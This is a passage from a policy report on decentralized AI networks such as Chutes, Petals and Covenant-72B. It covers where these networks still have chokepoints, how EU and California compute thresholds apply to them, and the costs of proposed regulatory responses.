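Pluralis relied on a data center to house its machines and a cloud company for storage. Either supplier could have refused to serve it, but Pluralis designed Agora to work with different cloud providers and could probably have moved. Its contributors had no similar way to replace Pluralis. The company says it eventually wants a system that works without central coordination, but this run did not test one.

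### Chutes customers can't go straight to a miner

Chutes' GPUs belong to many miners, but its documentation describes a "central validator and API server". According to Chutes, the software on a miner's machine protects the model with a password and accepts only signed requests from the validator. This makes it harder for miners to cheat, but it also means a customer Chutes has blocked can't use its system to reach a willing miner.

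Chutes controls customers' accounts and payments too. Customers can pay in TAO or other Bittensor tokens, but Chutes converts them into a dollar balance on its own system and does not refund deposits. A customer who lost access could also lose the remaining balance.

The company has already restricted access to some models, although for financial reasons. In February, Chutes announced that it would remove GLM-5, Kimi K2.5, Qwen 3.5 and MiniMax M2.5 from its Base subscription because they used too many resources (*Community Announcement*, 2026). The change shows that the company decides which customers can use the models and on what terms, though it did not refuse to host them altogether.

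If Chutes shut down, its miners would still have their GPUs. They could download published weights and serve a model with other software within hours. Finding customers and setting up a new payment system would take much longer.

### Removing, relocating and multiplying chokepoints

A network removes a chokepoint when a function no longer depends on any particular party. Petals removed the API chokepoint because the user's own program contacts the servers. If a different party can now refuse service, the chokepoint has only moved. For example, a Chutes customer doesn't depend on any one GPU owner but does depend on Chutes.

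Adding more parties can make a model either harder or easier to stop. Suppose that each party has a 10 percent chance of refusing a model, independently of the others. If any one of five hosts could run it, all five would have to refuse, and the chance of that is

0.1⁵ = 0.001 percent.

But if the network needs nine services and has only one supplier for each, the chance that at least one refuses is

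1 − 0.9⁹ = 61 percent.

With two possible suppliers for every service, this falls to 9 percent. Having thousands of GPU owners therefore helps much less if every request still has to go through one company.

### Can replaceable services make refusal harmless?

Advocates can reply that counting every supplier as a chokepoint overstates a network's fragility, because a replaceable service is a much weaker chokepoint than a single host. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, its users could not get the same model anywhere else. If Cloudflare had closed Covenant-72B's storage accounts, the participants could have switched to a competitor.

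This is a strong reply, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose a network needs nine services, and each supplier refuses once every ten years on average. If every replacement takes three days, the network loses

9 × 3 / 10 = 2.7 days a year.

Most users could tolerate that. But if one of the nine services takes 180 days to replace, the expected loss rises to about 20 days a year, almost all of it from that service. A network is therefore only about as resilient as its least replaceable part, which was Pluralis for Pluralis-8B and is the operator, Chutes, for the Chutes network.

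Chutes seems to agree that this is a weakness. In an August issue of *Last Week in Chutes*, the company said the network had to grow beyond one operating company (Khan, 2026). It described a future "federation" of providers in places such as the United States, Britain and Singapore, all using the same pool of GPUs. Each provider would follow its local laws. If one country restricted a model, the provider there would stop offering it and hand its share of the GPUs to a provider in a country where the model was still legal.

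The plan would improve on a single provider by giving customers several companies to choose from. It would work best against a restriction that applied only to companies selling access in one country. A broader law could also forbid GPU owners from running the model or prevent the local provider from handing over its capacity. The June order covered access by foreign nationals anywhere in the world, so a government's restrictions may extend beyond its borders. The providers would still share software and a blockchain, which could remain chokepoints.

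A customer using a model with published weights who loses an account at one cloud company can open one at another, often on the same day. Decentralized networks add possible hosts, including some that may ask fewer questions about their customers. These hosts could matter if the large cloud companies all refused a model, but so far there is no well-documented case of a decentralized network keeping an AI model available after ordinary hosts had turned it away.

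### The network still has to be useful

Central coordination makes a service easier to block but also easier to use, and a network that nobody can shut down offers little protection if people can't do useful work with it. Petals comes closest to running without a company as intermediary, but it was slow even when its public swarm was active, and it may no longer have enough servers to run a complete model. Chutes attracts far more use, partly because a company runs an API for it that works like any other.

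*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that distance between machines also slows jobs that require a lot of communication on networks such as Akash and io.net.

Renting one machine avoids this problem. A model that fits on it runs at normal speed, and if the owner refuses to host it, the customer can look for another machine. On Akash, the customer can do this through the blockchain even if the company behind the web console objects. For a published model that needs only a gaming card, there may be hundreds of alternatives. Larger models leave fewer options. In 2025, SemiAnalysis could not rent an H100 on Akash, even though nobody had refused to host its work.

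## Rules that rely on large, identifiable data centers

Anyone who can refuse to host a model can also help enforce a law against it, so chokepoints matter to governments as well as users. For training, the most useful chokepoint so far has been the large data center. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons computing power is easier to regulate than data or algorithms: large training runs use enough electricity for outsiders to detect them, governments can restrict who buys advanced chips, and developers can count the operations they perform. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and relatively few large data centers hold most of the computing power.

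Barnett also explains why controlling training is easier than controlling use. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but a handful can then run a copy of it.

Lawmakers have mostly relied on compute thresholds, which place extra duties on developers who train a model with more than a set number of FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats a threshold as a trigger for closer scrutiny, such as reporting and evaluations, because compute is only a proxy for what a model can do.

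These thresholds are based on the number of operations that went into a model, wherever the machines were. Spreading a run over a hundred sites therefore doesn't remove any legal duty, but it can make compliance harder to check. Ansari found that the EU, US and UK all relied on developers' self-reported compute figures and had no independent technical way to verify them. A huge data center provides an informal check, since its owner can't plausibly claim to train only small models. In November 2026, signatories of an open letter asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about compute, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

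### One company with many sites, or many owners

To enforce a rule on training, a government has to notice the run, identify who is responsible, inspect it and, if necessary, stop it. Each step is harder when the machines have many owners, but not when one company uses several sites.

| Step | One company, several data centers | Many independent contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the run | The sites, their power supply and the fiber between them are still large | No single site needs to stand out, so regulators depend more on what organizers disclose |
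| Identifying who is responsible | The company | The coordinator, if there is one |
| Inspecting it | One company holds the records | The coordinator may have logs, but the machines and their records belong to many owners, often in several countries |
| Stopping it | An order to the company | An order to the coordinator, if the run can't continue without it |

*Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, mainly concerns the first case. Researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that only around a dozen companies own enough data-center capacity to train frontier models, even across several locations. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases. Cloud companies already know which customers rent large amounts of computing power and could share that information with each other and with the government.

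This is convincing for companies such as Microsoft, whose linked data centers are among the industry's most conspicuous buildings. For networks of strangers, Transformer relied on Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, who thought it was almost impossible to train a frontier model on ordinary computers over the internet. Transformer's conclusion holds for now, although Epoch AI has since found that the main obstacle is hardware supply rather than internet speed.

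Transformer also warned that reinforcement learning could make training harder to monitor because it needs less communication. INTELLECT-2 was trained this way, but Prime Intellect organized the run, so a regulator would have known whom to contact.

Kryś and colleagues are more concerned about a future network with no coordinator. They argue that publishing a model's weights doesn't by itself let everyone run it at scale, because that still takes specialized hardware, usually in large clusters where governments can intervene. But a true peer-to-peer network might have no obvious party to hold accountable for either training or inference. The largest runs so far don't fit that description, since Pluralis could have stopped its run and Covenant-72B depended on a validator.

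### Covenant-72B and the current thresholds

Covenant-72B used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is above one important European threshold and far below the others. The EU figures below come from the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and the California figure comes from *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026).

| Rule | Threshold | Covenant-72B's compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
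| EU guidelines on general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP | 4.8 times the threshold | Basic duties probably apply |
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ FLOP | About 1/21 of it | No extra duties unless the Commission designates the model |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | About 1/208 of it | Not covered |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the lowest threshold, 10²³ FLOP of training compute. The threshold is only indicative, and the guidelines aren't legally binding. A model above it can fall outside the rules if it lacks general abilities, but that would be hard to argue for a language model that answers questions on many academic subjects. INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B are below the threshold, although the Commission can still treat a model below it as general-purpose if it is capable enough.

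The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, mainly to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. The National Law Review reports that the rules for general-purpose models stayed on their original timetable. In July, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave 10²³ FLOP as the indicative threshold. The 10²⁵ threshold is more controversial. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments wanted it updated because tens of models would soon exceed it. The Commission had not committed to a change, and there is no sign that it has made one since.

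The basic duties of Covenant-72B's developers would be light. Providers of general-purpose models normally have to document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data and, if they are outside the EU, appoint a representative there. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source license can avoid most of these duties, but they still need the copyright policy and the data summary.

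Covenant-72B's permissive license may qualify Covenant AI for the exemption. One condition is that the license allows people to use the model without monetization. Covenant AI didn't charge for the weights, but it could earn tokens as the owner of the subnet that trained the model, and it is unclear whether that would count as monetization.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

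California's law has narrower aims and a much higher threshold. According to Rahman, it requires developers to publish safety information and report incidents, bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and sets penalties of up to $1 million. A network would have to train a model with more than 200 times Covenant-72B's compute for these rules to apply.

### Who would be the "provider"?

The EU's duties fall on the provider, which the Commission defines as the entity that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. Offering the weights for download counts as placing the model on the market.

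Covenant AI fits this definition best. It designed the run, which it called "our first large-scale 72B LLM training run" in a progress report, and released the resulting model. Its later departure from Bittensor doesn't change who developed and released the model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, when several organizations build a model together, the provider is typically their coordinator or the consortium they formed.

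The owners of the 70 or more contributing accounts are much less likely to count as providers. They supplied computing power and received tokens, but they didn't choose the model's design or release it under their own names. Treating each of them as a provider would also require 70 parties to complete the same paperwork, although few of them would know much about the training data.

A website that hosts a copy of the weights does not become the provider either. Someone who trains the model further becomes the provider only if the extra training uses more than a third of the original compute. For Covenant-72B, that threshold is about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. If the original developer had clearly excluded use in the EU, responsibility would pass to a company that built the model into a product there.

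Teutonic-I, the model that Bittensor miners competed to improve, is a harder case. The subnet's team released it and is the most likely provider, but the miners did most or all of the training. Its total compute is also unknown, but with 8.6 billion parameters, it would have crossed 10²³ FLOP after about 1.9 trillion training tokens.

A run organized entirely by anonymous token holders would be even harder to regulate, as there might be no legal entity to fine. Regulators would probably turn to companies that offered the model to EU customers. That could limit the model's commercial use, but only after training had ended.

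### How much this changes

Clark wrote in April 2025 that much AI policy assumes only a few organizations can gather enough computing power to train powerful systems. Decentralized training could add "loose federations of organizations pooling compute" to that group if their models were good and made money. Clark predicted a decentralized training run for a model with 70 to 100 billion parameters by December 2025, and Covenant-72B's had started by then. But Covenant-72B performs roughly like a model from 2023, and no training network has shown that its models can earn enough to fund the next run. Open networks have added new developers, but not yet at the level that most concerns policymakers.

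Epoch AI makes the narrower claim that decentralized projects limit the scale of models that regulation can affect if the regulation depends on training taking place in large data centers. On present evidence, such rules can't reliably cover models of Covenant-72B's size but can still cover frontier models. The gap between decentralized and frontier training could narrow. A volunteer run on Folding@home's scale, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would exceed the EU's systemic-risk threshold but reach only a fifth of California's threshold.

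Better algorithms could matter sooner than bigger networks. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, it would take about 2.8 years for an ability that now requires 10²⁵ FLOP to require only as much compute as Covenant-72B used. At the fastest, it would take about nine months.

*Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, from the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes this as a basic flaw in the approach. If lawmakers leave a threshold unchanged, cheaper computing subjects more and more small companies to the rules. If they raise it, they miss smaller models that have become just as capable. The article favors preparing for widespread AI over trying to control its development. But a threshold can be a useful first filter if regulators update it and can add models individually.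 The EU's law allows both, although the delay over the 10²⁵ figure suggests that updates may come slowly.

Developers see wider access as the main purpose of decentralized training. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) argues that a few companies' control of chips and cloud services shapes who can make AI, and that networks of smaller participants could train capable models if consumer hardware could handle the work. Hyperdimensional points out that most universities have a few hundred GPUs at best and would gain from pooling them. Kryś and colleagues add that training models where data is stored could use private data without collecting it in one place. So far access has widened only modestly, since the largest open training run still required servers that few people own.

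Kryś and colleagues suggest judging decentralized AI by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already do. By that standard, Covenant-72B adds very little risk, because anyone can download stronger models from ordinary developers. The researchers also expect export controls on chips to remain useful, since training over the internet still needs large amounts of hardware. They don't say whether decentralized AI is good or bad overall.

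### Proposed responses and their costs

The simplest response is to place duties on whoever coordinates a run. The EU's definition of a provider already does much of this, and it suits current networks because companies organized the largest runs. A law could also require coordinators to report a run's expected compute before it starts. Well-funded start-ups could comply easily, but a university group or volunteer project might struggle with the paperwork. Requiring coordinators to identify every participant would be more intrusive and would end the anonymous participation that Bittensor allows. It could also encourage developers to build networks without a coordinator.

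Governments could instead require companies that rent out GPUs to verify large customers' identities. Ansari considers this feasible in the near term and describes a proposal in which cloud companies would count chip-hours without looking at customers' data or code. Each company would see only its own customers, so Kryś and colleagues think detection would be difficult unless companies shared information. Applying the rule to marketplaces such as Vast.ai and Akash would reduce privacy for customers who only want to run a published model, though an exemption for small rentals would spare most of them.

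Monitoring what the chips do is harder. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative cloud environments, but that nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to avoid detection. If the software wrongly flagged 5 percent of 100,000 lawful scientific jobs, investigators would have to sort through 5,000 false alarms.

Meters built into the chips could be more reliable, but they don't yet exist in a form suitable for regulation. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the chips would take another four years to spread widely. Even if work began in 2026, meters would not be common until late 2031 at the earliest. The millions of chips already in use would lack meters, and owners of new chips would have to accept hardware that reports on its owners or can restrict what they run.

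Barnett and Rahman support stronger measures. Both are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors strict limits on advanced AI. Rahman recommends registering clusters above set limits on speed or memory, along with chip tracking, forensic accounting and channels for whistleblowers. Both build on an earlier proposal that would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitor runs above 10²² FLOP and register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Under that proposal, Covenant-72B would have been legal but monitored, and each node with eight B200s would have needed registration because it is about as fast as 18 H100s.

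So would many university departments and small companies. A memory limit could also affect people who never train anything, because running a large model privately takes a lot of memory. Barnett also discusses monitoring internet traffic and restricting research on distributed training. Monitoring would threaten the privacy of people who have nothing to do with AI, and restricting research would hold back methods that help ordinary data centers cope with hardware failures.

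Whether such measures are justified depends mostly on how dangerous the next models are. Barnett wants governments to keep the ability to halt AI development if they come to see it as a catastrophic threat, and that ability requires near-certainty that nobody is training in secret. Barnett acknowledges that the measures are less useful to governments that would accept much less certainty. The measures would be far out of proportion for a law that requires a copyright policy and a data summary.

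Rules on releasing weights would apply no matter where a model was trained. The EU already has a mild version, since open-source developers lose their exemptions once a model counts as a systemic risk. A stricter rule could require safety tests before release or forbid releasing some models. Such a rule would suit a system like Agora, whose operator can keep the complete weights from participants. In a run like Covenant-72B, every node already holds a full copy, so the rule would have to apply before outsiders joined.

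Such a rule would also affect researchers who study published models, companies that adapt them and people who run them privately. Applying it to a model no more capable than those already available would burden these groups with almost no gain in safety. The case for the rule is stronger when a model has dangerous abilities that no public model has, because publication can't be undone.
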